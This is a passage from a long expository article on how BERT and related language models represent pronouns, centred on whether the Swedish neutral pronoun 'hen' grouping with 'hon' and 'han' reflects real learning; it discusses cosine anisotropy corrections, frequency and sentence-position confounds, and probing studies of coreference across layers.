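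They also trained two copies of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and left position embeddings out of one. Only the copy with position embeddings developed outlier dimensions. This result is not conclusive, because the copy without them was a very poor language model, with a perplexity of 354 against 4.3, and may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little about sentences. However, Timkey and van Schijndel independently found that outlier dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input.

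Position can't explain everything, though. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) also reports high average cosines in models that process speech, images or single characters. When the researchers passed random embeddings through one BERT-style layer with untrained weights, the outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs. A small part of the rise may therefore come from the network's design rather than its training.

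### Correcting the cosines

The simplest correction is Ethayarajh's, which subtracts the average for random words in the same layer:

$$\text{adjusted cosine} = \cos(a, b) - \text{average cosine of random pairs in that layer}$$

The next table applies it to invented cosines for *hen*, using the English averages for random pairs.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hen* and *han* (invented) | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
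| *hen* and *bok* (invented) | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| Random pairs (English BERT) | 0.15 | 0.38 | +0.23 |
| *hen* and *han*, adjusted | 0.10 | 0.22 | +0.12 |
| *hen* and *bok*, adjusted | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

The correction removes about two thirds of the rise for *hen* and *han*, and after it, *hen* and *bok* have moved slightly apart. But in layer 6, *hen* is still closer to *han* than to *bok* by 0.15, because the correction subtracts the same number from both similarities. Plotting *bok* alongside the pronouns therefore already achieves part of what this correction does.

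Subtracting the random average doesn't correct for the compression of the scale. One way to do that is to use self-similarity as a ceiling, since *hen* can hardly be expected to resemble *han* more than one *han* resembles another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two occurrences of *han* in different sentences have a cosine of 0.75 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 6. In layer 1, *hen* is then 0.10 above the random average, or 17% of the possible 0.60. In layer 6 it is 0.22 above, or 69% of the possible 0.32. On this measure *hen* has moved much closer to *han*, even though most of the rise in the raw cosine was general, so corrections can strengthen the Swedish finding as well as weaken it.

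Other methods change the vectors before comparing them. Subtracting (3,3) from (4,3) and (3,4) restores the original vectors and their cosine of 0. In a real model, the vector to subtract is the mean over a large sample of text. Using a small sample can distort the comparison. For example, the mean of just these two vectors is (3.5,3.5), and subtracting it leaves two opposite vectors with a cosine of −1. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to centre the Swedish vectors on the mean of a few pronouns and *bok*.

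Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so an outlier dimension has no more weight than the others. For tests that use cosines to detect social bias in word vectors, *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) recommends whitening, which also removes the correlations between dimensions. A more drastic option is to delete the outlier dimensions, or the few directions in which the vectors vary most.

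Rank-based measures replace each number in a vector with its rank. The vector (0.2, −0.5, 30, 0.1) becomes (3, 1, 4, 2), so the 30 counts only as the largest of four numbers. The measures then calculate the correlation between the two vectors' ranks.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several of these methods with people's ratings of how similar or related two words are, using 4,577 pairs. Standardising did best overall, although it didn't help in BERT's early layers. Using ranks helped in every layer of all four models they tested, but often by less. With raw cosines, the upper layers seemed to represent word meaning worse than the middle ones, but after correction they did about as well or better, so the apparent decline had come largely from the measure. On a different task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Luo and colleagues improved BERT's best accuracy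 only from 67.5% to 68.4% by setting the outlier dimension to zero.

Whether a correction helps depends on the model. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models, scoring each measure by its rank correlation with the correct labels for pairs of sentences. In the nine models where a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance, a rank-based measure beat cosine by 0.053 on average. In the other ten, no alternative made a useful difference. Removing the ten strongest directions raised cosine's average score from 0.324 to 0.417 in the first group but lowered it by 0.014 in the second, where those directions apparently held useful information.

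English BERT-base was in the group of nine, though near the boundary at 1.5%, and multilingual BERT was just outside it at 0.5%. It is hard to guess where Swedish BERT would fall. Parupudi also used one vector per sentence, which for BERT was an average over the sentence's words, so the results for single pronouns could differ.

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) measures average cosine in each layer alongside IsoScore, which shows how evenly the vectors use the available dimensions. Adding the same vector, such as (3,3), to every embedding doesn't change IsoScore. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) points to text length as another influence on cosine, since the embeddings of longer texts tend to be more alike.

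Even a corrected cosine measures only how close two vectors are, which is a poor guide to the information they hold. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compares two vectors for each sentence, the average of its word vectors and the vector of the marker at its start. In Electra and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT, these were almost at right angles, yet classifiers trained on either did about equally well on a large set of linguistic tasks. In RoBERTa the two were close together but gave very different results on some tasks. The vectors for *hen* and *han* could likewise be close in layer 6 but differ in the information needed to work out who each pronoun refers to.

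### One noun as the baseline

The noun *bok* was a reasonable check for a general rise in similarity. If all the vectors had shifted in the same direction, *hen* would have moved towards *bok* about as much as towards *han*. But *bok* differs from the pronouns in many ways. It is a noun and refers to a thing, it is probably much rarer than *han* and *hon*, and it can be a subject or an object, whereas *han* and *hon* are subject forms. It probably also appears at different points in a sentence. Any of these differences could have kept *bok* apart from the pronouns while *hen* moved closer to them.

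Word frequency affects cosine similarity in two ways that together might produce the Swedish pattern. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports that in older embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings justify. If BERT's starting embeddings have the same flaw, *hen* would begin far from *hon* and *han* simply because it is rarer.

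The other effect, in the upper layers, is that more frequent words have lower cosines. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared English words in context, using vectors averaged over BERT's last four layers, and found this effect even when people had rated the pairs as equally similar. Among the most frequent tenth of the words in one test, people judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but by a cutoff based on cosine only 25% did. Using ten occurrences each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues also showed that the vectors of frequent words are more spread out.

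*Hon* and *han* are both very common, so their cosine may be underestimated in the upper layers, more than the cosine of *hen* and *han*. That would narrow the gap between the two cosines, and *hen* would seem to become more like the other two pronouns. The effect is probably modest, since frequency alone explained only 6% of the variation in cosine between different words. But it would shift the cosines in the same direction as the Swedish result, and comparing *hen* with *bok* doesn't control for it.

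Similarity could also depend on whether a word is in the first or second sentence, which BERT marks with a learned segment vector. In *What do you mean, BERT?*, Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically that residual connections carry part of this vector to the last layer. They also found that a word's segment noticeably affected its final vector, although the segment has nothing to do with the word's meaning. If *bok* came from first sentences and the pronouns from second ones, this alone would make the pronouns look more like a group.

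Brandl and colleagues also plotted the other Swedish pronouns, which are a much better comparison for *hen* than *bok* is. *Jag* (I) and *vi* (we) are common, refer to people and can be the subject of a sentence. Swedish verbs do not change with the person of the subject, so *jag* can replace *hen* in *Hen skulle få besök på kvällen* without any other change. If *hen* moved closer to *hon* and *han* than *jag* and *vi* did, the group is more specific than "frequent words for people that can start a sentence". The figure shows the three third-person pronouns moving closer together, which supports this reading, but Brandl and colleagues do not report how much the shift exceeded that of the other pronouns.

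### The same slot in the sentence

A rare word's vector could also become more similar to those of *hon* and *han* just because the word appears where those pronouns usually do. Suppose BERT reads *Hen skulle få besök på kvällen* and the same sentence with *Han* in place of *Hen*. The two pronouns may start with very different embeddings, but they have the same position and neighbours.

Some of the visible words in BERT's training were random replacements, so training pushed the model to use those neighbours even when a word was visible. The vector at the start of the sentence therefore has to include information about what normally comes before *skulle få besök* (would have visitors), most likely a person and quite possibly a pronoun. That information is the same whether the visible word is *hen* or *han*. As the layers add more of it, the starting embeddings make up a smaller part of each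 vector and the cosine rises.

Suppose *hen* starts as (1,0) and *han* as (0,1), and the slot in the sentence adds (3,3) to both. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.96, although the added vector carries no information about *hen* itself. A rare noun or a misspelling in the same slot might move towards *han* in much the same way.

Subtracting the average for random pairs would not remove this effect, because random words come from different sentences and different slots. Comparing *hen* with *bok* would not remove it either, unless *bok* stood in the pronoun's slot. This explanation is an inference from how BERT works, and Brandl and colleagues did not test it. It would explain much less if the pronouns came from unrelated sentences, though pronouns would still tend to appear in similar slots.

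Some indirect evidence supports this. Ethayarajh found that words in the same BERT sentence are more alike than random words in every layer, even after correction. But the extra similarity mostly shrank towards the top layers, which doesn't suggest that shared context simply overwhelms the differences between words. The study compared words in different positions, so it doesn't show how alike two words become when one replaces the other in the same position.

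### Better comparisons

The best test of the slot explanation is to put nouns in the pronoun's place. *Grannen skulle få besök på kvällen* (The neighbour would have visitors in the evening) is as natural as the version with *hen*. If *grannen* moves towards *han* as much as *hen* does, the slot is enough to explain the result. If *hen* moves further, the model is probably also using something it has learned about the word. Some of the nouns should be about as rare as *hen*, so that their starting embeddings have had similarly little training.

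Many nouns are better than one, because a single noun doesn't show the normal range. Using 200 nouns would show whether *hen* came closer to *han* than, say, 95% of them did. Frequent function words such as *och* (and) and *inte* (not) would help to separate frequency from word class, because they are at least as common as pronouns but can't be the subject of a sentence. If *hen* moved towards them as much as it moved towards *han*, the model might only be treating *hen* more like a common word.

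Comparison with an untrained model would show how much of the rise comes from the network's design. Some convergence is likely, since even one untrained layer made vectors slightly more alike in the experiment by Godey and colleagues. The comparison model could keep Swedish BERT's trained starting embeddings and randomise only the 12 layers above them. *Hen* would then start exactly as far from *hon* and *han* as in the real model. Any move closer would come from mixing in information from the same neighbouring words and from the rest of the architecture, without any learned knowledge of how Swedish uses pronouns.

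## Other measurements of how pronouns group together

In the Swedish comparison, *hen* moved close to *hon* and *han* by layer 6. No one appears to have repeated that comparison in another language or a newer model, even in 2025 or 2026. The closest studies are of English and measure different vectors, so they can support or weaken the Swedish result only indirectly.

### Hiding the pronoun

English *they* can refer to a group or to one person. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT can use the surrounding text to tell the two uses apart. For plural *they*, the researchers took Wikipedia passages in which one sentence mentioned at least two people and the next contained *they* and no other pronoun. Singular *they* is rare on Wikipedia, so the researchers took examples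 of it from the Non-Binary Wiki, a site about non-binary people and topics. They also collected Wikipedia sentences with *he* and *she*, checked the use of each pronoun by hand, and replaced all the pronouns with the mask symbol.

They then trained BERT as a classifier, first on sentences with *I* or *we*, and then to separate plural *they* from one of the singular pronouns. The test used only new sentences with plural *they*, so the right answer was always "plural". The classifier was right 83.3% of the time when the singular pronoun in training was *he*, 67.7% when it was singular *they*, and 83.1% for a third pronoun, apparently *she*.

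Dev and colleagues conclude that BERT distinguishes plural *they* less well from singular *they* than from *he*. But a classifier that labeled everything "plural" would have scored 100%, so the accuracies mean little without results for singular sentences. The paper's appendix describes the vectors for *he*, *she* and singular *they* as "similarly separable" from those for plural *they*, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy gap of almost 16 points.

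Verbs could explain much of the gap. A blank before *was* can hold *he* but not *they*, whereas singular and plural *they* both take *were*. The verb could therefore often help the classifier trained on *he*, but not the one trained on singular *they*. The singular *they* classifier did have another clue, because its singular and plural examples came from different websites.

Masking the pronoun also changes what the vector represents. Apart from position information, every masked token starts with the same embedding, so any other difference between two masked vectors must come from the surrounding words. The classifiers were therefore sorting contexts by whether they called for a singular or a plural pronoun. The Swedish study may instead have varied the pronoun and kept the sentence the same. Measuring what BERT has learned about *hen* itself requires leaving the pronoun visible.

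The grouping here is by number, and the study did not compare layers. To get the number right, a model has to use the earlier mention of two people, though it could do this just by counting the names. This makes the test closer to pronoun resolution than the Swedish one.

Newer models score much higher on a related task. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had people and language models sort 174 uses of *they* from Reddit into plural, generic singular (*any expert worth their salt*) and specific singular. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators. These figures are not directly comparable with BERT's 67.7% because the pronoun was visible and there were three categories. Hartmann tested the models' answers but not their vectors.

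### Pronouns without a sentence

Talat and Lauscher (2022), in *Back to the Future*, removed the context instead. They gave RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT, one word at a time between its start and end markers. They compared the forms of *he* and *she* with those of *xe* by measuring how similar each set was to the word *person*:

$$d = \text{average}\,\cos(\textit{person}, \textit{he/she}\text{ forms}) - \text{average}\,\cos(\textit{person}, \textit{xe}\text{ forms})$$

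A positive $d$ means that the *he* and *she* forms are closer to *person*. The researchers calculated $d$ for every run of consecutive layers, from single layers to the whole network, averaging each word's vectors over the run. It was positive for almost all runs, but the runs overlap heavily, so this is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would provide. Because $d$ is a difference between cosines from the same layers, a general rise in similarity from anisotropy largely cancels out.

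Both sets of pronouns are third-person singular and cover the same cases, so person, number and case can't explain the gap. Frequency probably explains some of it. Dev and colleagues counted 15 million uses of *he* in English Wikipedia and about 4,500 of *xe*, most of them as the name of an organisation.

Talat and Lauscher then trained the model further on Wikipedia text in which they had replaced every form of *he* and *she* with the matching form of *xe*. Afterwards the *xe* forms were closer to *person* in almost every run of layers. A pronoun's place among the vectors therefore depends on the text a model was trained on, as Brandl and colleagues suspected for *hen*. But the replacement gave *xe* the frequency and the typical contexts of the older pronouns, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

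Unlike *hen*, *xe* did not catch up with the older pronouns in the higher layers of the original model. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because *xe* is much more marginal in English than *hen* is in Swedish, and a pronoun could move towards *he* without moving towards *person*. The experiment shows that a model can separate familiar pronouns from an unfamiliar one when there is no antecedent to find.

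### *Me* and *my* in the last layer

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, looked for groups without choosing the words in advance. They ran 4,780 English sentences through BERT-base and made a map of the vectors in each layer. Their program sorts the vectors by length into overlapping ranges (80 in the pronoun example), finds clusters of nearby vectors within each range, and links any two clusters that share a vector. In the resulting network, a gradual change appears as a chain and a split as a fork.

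In layer 12, one chain began with clusters that contained both *me* and *my*, then split into a branch for each. It included no second- or third-person pronouns. The chain therefore groups pronouns first by person and then by grammatical role, since *me* is an object and *my* is a possessive.

One sentence in the *my* branch was "I was riding on me bike", where *me* is a dialect form of *my*. BERT had grouped the word by its role rather than its spelling. This fits the idea that *hen* might be grouped with *hon* and *han* because of its position in the sentence.

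This is a single example, and Rathore and colleagues warn that users of such maps may adjust the settings until they see what they hope for. They describe the pronoun fork only in layer 12, so the layer where it first appears is unclear. The maps also sort vectors by length, which cosine similarity ignores, so neighbours on a map need not have an especially high cosine similarity.

### Grammatical person from layer 7

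The clearest layer-by-layer evidence comes from Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*. They gave BERT 522 sentences of two or three words, such as *He smiles*, and took the vector of the marker at the start of each. They then tried to predict the distance $D$ between any two sentences from the grammatical features on which they differ:

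$$D^2(s_i, s_j) = \sum_f w_f \,\Delta_f(s_i, s_j)$$

$\Delta_f$ is 1 if the sentences differ on feature $f$ and 0 if they don't. *He smiles* and *I smiled* differ in person and tense, so their predicted squared distance is the weight for person plus the weight for tense. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each layer. They measured how much a feature mattered by shuffling its values and checking how much worse the predictions became.

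Whether a sentence was a question or a statement mattered most in every layer. The type of subject, a pronoun or a noun (*He smiles*, *The boy smiles*), came second, and tense came third. Person (*He smiles*, *I smile*) made a detectable difference only from layer 7 onwards. The four features ranked in the same order in 25 other copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. In an untrained BERT, the importance of each feature hardly changed from layer to layer, so the late rise in the importance of person comes from training.

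However, a simple classifier could identify all four features perfectly from every layer. Information about person was present from the start but began to separate the sentences only in later layers. The Swedish result might have a similar explanation. Layer 1 could already encode that *hen* is a pronoun, even if this information noticeably affects the cosines only in higher layers.

Layer 7 is close to layer 6, by which *hen* had joined the other Swedish pronouns, but the two numbers come from different measurements. Jalouzot and colleagues measured a vector for the sentence. That vector receives information about the pronoun only through attention, so it could change later than the pronoun's own vector. Person also affects the verb in English (*smiles*, *smile*), so some of the effect may not come from the pronoun. *He* has no antecedent in a sentence as short as *He smiles*, so a rise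 in the middle layers does not have to come from pronoun resolution.

### Gender from the first layer

Gender follows a different pattern. Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, wrote two versions of a text that differed only in 11 pairs of gendered words, such as *queen* and *king*. They subtracted the vectors of one version from those of the other to find the direction in each layer that best captured the difference. This direction separated 404 feminine words from 595 masculine words well in every layer of BERT-base. It also stayed close to the direction in the starting embeddings, so the later layers had mostly passed on a distinction already present in those embeddings.

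*He* and *she* can form a close pair and still differ reliably in gender, because two vectors can have a high cosine similarity and differ clearly along one of their 768 dimensions. The words in this test were mostly nouns, such as *baroness* and *barman*.

Newer models show hints of the same early pattern. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one of two datasets, most neurons linked to gender in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were in early layers. On the other dataset, Llama had few such neurons, mostly in its first layer and its last few.

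### Differences between words fade

*Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) found the same general rise in cosine between different words in BERT for pairs of sentences with the same meaning, whether or not the words themselves corresponded in meaning. This rise may explain part of the movement of *hen* towards *han*.

The spelling of a word also matters less in the higher layers. *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2021) automatically grouped the vectors of a word's occurrences and checked whether the groups matched its forms, such as singular and plural. The score was about 0.9 in layer 1 and 0.4 in layer 12 (1 is a perfect match). *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) tested older and newer models and found that a word became harder to identify from its vectors in deeper layers, most of all in BERT-type models, while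 grammatical features such as tense and number stayed readable throughout. This suggests that *hen* and *han* would lose some of what distinguishes them as words but keep the grammatical features they share.

*Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations* (2022) reports that function words such as prepositions begin in a few clusters and spread out as they take on information from the words around them. If pronouns do the same, *hen* and *han* might be close in matching sentences and much further apart in unrelated ones.

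### Reusing a pronoun

If close grouping were a sign of competence, a model should handle *they* better than *xe*. *They* is a common word with its own entry in BERT's vocabulary, while *xe* has no entry and is about a thousand times rarer in Wikipedia. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) introduced RUFF, a dataset that tests whether models can keep using the pronoun they have been given for someone. In one example, an accountant has eaten so much that "her stomach was full". The next sentence is about what the accountant charges for tax returns and has a gap where *her* should go.

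The researchers made four versions of each text by filling the gap with the matching form of *he*, *she*, *they* or *xe*. To score a version, they hid its word pieces in turn and added up the model's log probabilities for them. The version with the highest total counted as the model's answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and two people who did the task were each right 99.8% of the time.

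BERT-large, the bigger of the two original BERT models, chose the correct pronoun in 78% of cases for *xe* but only 60% for singular *they*. Most other models of BERT's type also did better on *xe*. Gautam and colleagues say this needs further investigation. BERT may have learned *they* mainly as a plural, and so be less likely to choose it for one person. If so, BERT could group *they* with the other pronouns and still have difficulty using it for a single person.

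A model could score 100% on RUFF by copying the first pronoun in each text, which is always the right answer, so the high score for *xe* doesn't show that BERT understands the word either. When the researchers added a sentence about another person with a different pronoun, accuracy fell by an average of 34 percentage points across models. As they added more such sentences, models of BERT's type partly recovered, but BERT-large tended to revert to the pronoun it would predict without any context. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines how newer models do this task internally, but doesn't include *xe*.

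BERT's scores also depend heavily on the test method. Dev and colleagues gave BERT texts such as *Alex went to the hospital for their appointment. [MASK] was feeling sick.* and counted how often its most probable word was the matching pronoun. It was right 86.1% of the time for *he*, 78.5% for *she* and 52.1% for *they*, but never for *xe*, which Dev and colleagues attribute to the word's absence from BERT's vocabulary. Gautam and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring whole sentences, in which *xe* can be split into pieces. The gap between BERT's 0% on *xe* in the first test and 78% in the second is therefore largely due to the difference in method. BERT did poorly on *they* in both tests.

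RUFF gives a good reason not to infer from the Swedish cosines that the model can use *hen* correctly. It doesn't disprove a link between grouping and competence, because Gautam and colleagues did not measure the distances between BERT-large's pronouns, and Talat and Lauscher used a different model. Similarly, in research on syntax, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that how well a classifier could read sentence structure from a model's vectors did not generally explain the model's scores on grammar tests.

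### A plumber who stays male

*Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) shows that a model can separate words by gender and still make poor use of a pronoun. The researchers trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and saved copies during training. After about 20 passes through the training text, a straight boundary clearly separated the vectors of male and female words. The researchers then checked which side of the boundary the vectors of professions fell on in sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* (She is a plumber).

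The model did far better when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the job. The vector for *loodgieter* often stayed on the male side even after *zij*, although the two words refer to the same person. The singular verb *is* shows that *zij* means "she" here, although the word can also mean "they" in Dutch, which might make it a weaker clue than *hij* (he). Klein and colleagues followed information from a pronoun to a later noun, but resolving *hen* after *the carpenter* requires information to pass from an earlier noun to the pronoun.

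## Whether a pronoun's vector carries its antecedent, and in which layers

If BERT links *hen* to a carpenter in one text and to a queen in another, the two vectors for *hen* should differ accordingly. Measuring the distance between *hen* and *han* can't show this difference. Researchers have looked for it by comparing a pronoun's vectors across sentences with different antecedents, and by training classifiers to match pronouns with nouns. Most of this work is on English.

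### *Him* and *himself*

In *The person believes that the politician loves himself*, grammar requires *himself* to refer to the politician. *Him* in the same place can't refer to the politician, so the person is the natural antecedent. In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) generated 1,828 sentences of the first kind and 1,826 of the second, with varying nouns, and tested which of the two nouns the pronoun's vector reflected more.

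The researchers used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of distances instead of single vectors. They first measured how much the vector for *himself* differs between each pair of sentences in a sample. They then checked whether these differences follow the same pattern as those in a second set of vectors, whose contents they chose.

Suppose the antecedents in three sentences are a politician, a senator and a baker. If the vector for *himself* reflects its antecedent, it should differ little between the politician's sentence and the senator's, and more between either of those and the baker's. The distances in this table are invented:

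| Antecedents of the two sentences | BERT's vectors for *himself* | Vectors built from the antecedents | Vectors built from the other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| politician, senator | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| politician, baker | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| senator, baker | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

BERT's distances are in the same order as those built from the antecedents, so the rank correlation between them is 1. The rank correlation between BERT's distances and those built from the other nouns is −0.5. Rank correlation depends only on order, so it isn't affected by BERT's distances being much smaller.

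Lepori and McCoy built the comparison vectors from GloVe, an older set of embeddings that gives each word one fixed list of 300 numbers. They joined the pronoun's GloVe embedding to that of the antecedent, the other noun, or a random noun not in the sentence. They drew 100 samples, each with 200 sentences and therefore 19,900 pairs of sentences. They used ranks to measure the distance between two BERT vectors, so anisotropy or a single outlier dimension should have little influence on the result.

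| Average match with BERT's pronoun vectors | Antecedent | Other noun in the sentence | Noun from outside the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with *himself* | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| Sentences with *him* | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

The antecedent matched best in both sets, and every difference within a row was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The vector can't just be reflecting the nearest noun or the first noun, because the antecedent is the nearer noun for *himself* and the farther one for *him*.

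The preference for the antecedent is modest, though. With *himself*, the antecedent's lead over the other noun was 0.021, smaller than the other noun's lead of 0.033 over the outside noun. Much of the information about the antecedent in the pronoun's vector could therefore come from the general mixing of information between words in a sentence. The p-values also provide little evidence about other sentences, because the samples are far from independent. The 100 samples contain 20,000 sentences drawn from about 1,800, so each sentence appears about 11 times on average.

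Lepori and McCoy examined only the last layer of BERT-base, because Ethayarajh had found that vectors there depend most on context. Their result shows that layer 12 contains some information about the antecedent, but it doesn't show in which layer that information first appears. The result also concerns a rule of grammar that applies within one sentence, and no such rule connects *hen* with a carpenter mentioned in the sentence before.

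### Weighting the layers

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's vectors while keeping the model frozen (unchanged). In edge probing, the probe receives the vectors of one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label. For coreference, it might receive the vectors for *President Obama* and *he* and predict whether they refer to the same person.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used edge probing to find out which layers matter for which tasks. One of their measurements gives the probe a mixture of all the layers. For BERT-base, the vector $h$ that the probe receives is

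$$h = \sum_{l=0}^{12} s_l h_l$$

up to an overall scaling. $h_l$ is the word's vector at layer $l$, with layer 0 as the starting embedding, and the weights $s_l$ are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns these weights during training, so a layer with a large weight was useful for the task.

The other measurement adds the layers one at a time. The researchers train one probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and record how much each new layer improves the score. If $\Delta_l$ is the improvement from adding layer $l$, the expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by improvement:

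$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{l} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l} \Delta_l}$$

In a hypothetical four-layer model, the probe scores 70% on the starting embeddings, then 72%, 78%, 80% and 80% as each layer is added. The improvements are 2, 6, 2 and 0 points, so the expected layer is (1×2 + 2×6 + 3×2 + 4×0)/10, or 2.

Tenney and colleagues found that the tasks came in the same order across BERT's layers as in older language-processing software: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. Coreference came after syntax in both BERT-base and the 24-layer BERT-large. This order is an average over many examples. In individual sentences, the model often departed from it and used higher-level information to revise a low-level decision, such as a word's part of speech.

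De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained similar probes on a Dutch BERT and on multilingual BERT, using Dutch text, and found roughly the same order of tasks as in English. The weights usually peaked in layers 5 to 9 and then declined, with an earlier peak in the multilingual model. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the last layers lose general information because the model has to turn its vectors back into particular word pieces. Coreference was by far the hardest task, with accuracy of 63% to 73%, compared with 98% to 99% for named entities.

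They also warn against averaging a probe's layer weights. If a probe gave half its weight to layer 2 and half to layer 10, the average would be layer 6, which it had not used at all. Their part-of-speech probes made different mistakes at different layers, even where overall scores were similar. Information about a single task was spread through the network, so calling any one part of it "the coreference layer" would be misleading.

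### Longer distances, later layers

Coreference may emerge in later layers partly because the expressions it connects tend to be far apart. Named entities such as *New York* are a few words long, while a pronoun and its antecedent can be in different sentences. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested how much this distance matters. They repeated the cumulative measurement on BERT-base with seven tasks and confirmed the earlier results, then sorted the examples by the length of text each involved.

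As longer examples were included, the expected layer rose for coreference and for three other tasks that relate two parts of a sentence, including parsing. Giving two tasks the same distribution of example lengths changed the gap between their expected layers by up to 1.24 layers.

The length of the examples could even reverse the order of two tasks. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples of similar length, parsing always had a lower expected layer than named entities. But when they used only long examples for parsing (nine words or more) and short ones for named entities (three to five), parsing seemed to happen later. By choosing the lengths for each task, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

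That number is less damaging than it sounds, because most of the 5,040 ways to rank seven tasks remained impossible. The one ranking given in full still puts coreference after both syntactic tasks. The experiment does undermine the idea that a task's type fixes its place in the network. For instance, the gap between coreference and semantic roles could be large or negligible depending on the lengths.

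This matters for the Swedish study because its sentences are short. In the pair about the 70-year-old, only about five words separate *hen* from its antecedent. BERT might link the two in a lower layer than the average for coreference in newspapers and other long texts, so that average can't show that layer 6 is too early for *hen*.

### Scores that hardly need the layers

An expected layer also doesn't measure how much the layers contribute. If the improvements in the four-layer example were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 points instead of 2, 6 and 2, the expected layer would still be 2.

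*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) reports scores for a linear probe, which can only multiply its inputs by learned weights and add up the results. The probe took one layer of BERT-base at a time as input. The table compares its scores on coreference with its scores on naming the relation in meaning between two words, such as a verb and its object.

| Score of a linear probe (%) | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
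|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two words refer to the same thing? | 74.9 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| How are two words related in meaning? | 80.4 | 87.5 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 90.1 |

The score for relations in meaning rose by almost 13 points to a clear peak at layer 8. The coreference score was highest at layer 11, at 76.9%, just two points above the score from the starting embeddings, where the probe had no information from the rest of the sentence.

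A probe could do well on this test without using the sentence to find out what the pronoun refers to. In half of the pairs, the two words refer to the same thing. In the other half, the researchers replaced the antecedent with a random expression that refers to something else in the text. If the pronoun is *she*, the replacement might be *company* or *they*, which a probe can reject without any context. The probe could simply learn that *she* is compatible with *Victoria* but not with *company*.

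In *Exploring Span Representations in Neural Coreference Resolution*, Kahardipraja, Vyshnevska and Loáiciga (2020) got much higher scores from a more flexible probe that could use whole expressions, such as *President Obama*. The probe was right 90.4% of the time with vectors from the last layer of BERT-base and 91.5% with BERT-large. With versions of BERT trained further on coreference, the scores rose to 92.9% and 93.7%.

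Kahardipraja and colleagues checked whether the probe itself was responsible for the accuracy by replacing one vector in each pair with a random one. With the further-trained models, accuracy fell to 64.8% and 67.5%, so the probe relied on information in the original vectors. But a random replacement also removes any information about compatibility, so the check can't show whether the probe identified the right person or only a suitable one. They didn't test the starting embeddings, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

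The difference between about 77% and 90% also illustrates a general problem with probes. A thesis, *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), notes that a high score could mean either that the vectors contain a lot of information or that a powerful probe has learned to do the task itself. It describes an alternative, Voita and Titov's minimum description length probe, which accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy. A probe that needs a complicated rule to find the antecedent then scores worse than one that needs only a simple rule.

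The type of probe can affect how accuracy changes from layer to layer, as well as how high it is overall. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that words became harder to identify in the upper layers, and that this affected linear probes more than probes with an extra layer of their own. Some of the information was apparently still there but harder for a linear probe to read. The study didn't test coreference, but the same effect could make one layer look best for finding antecedents with a linear probe and a different layer look best with a more flexible one.

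Even a perfect score would show only that the information is available. BERT might never use it to predict a word. Showing that it does requires changing something inside the model and observing the effect on its predictions.

### Choosing between two names

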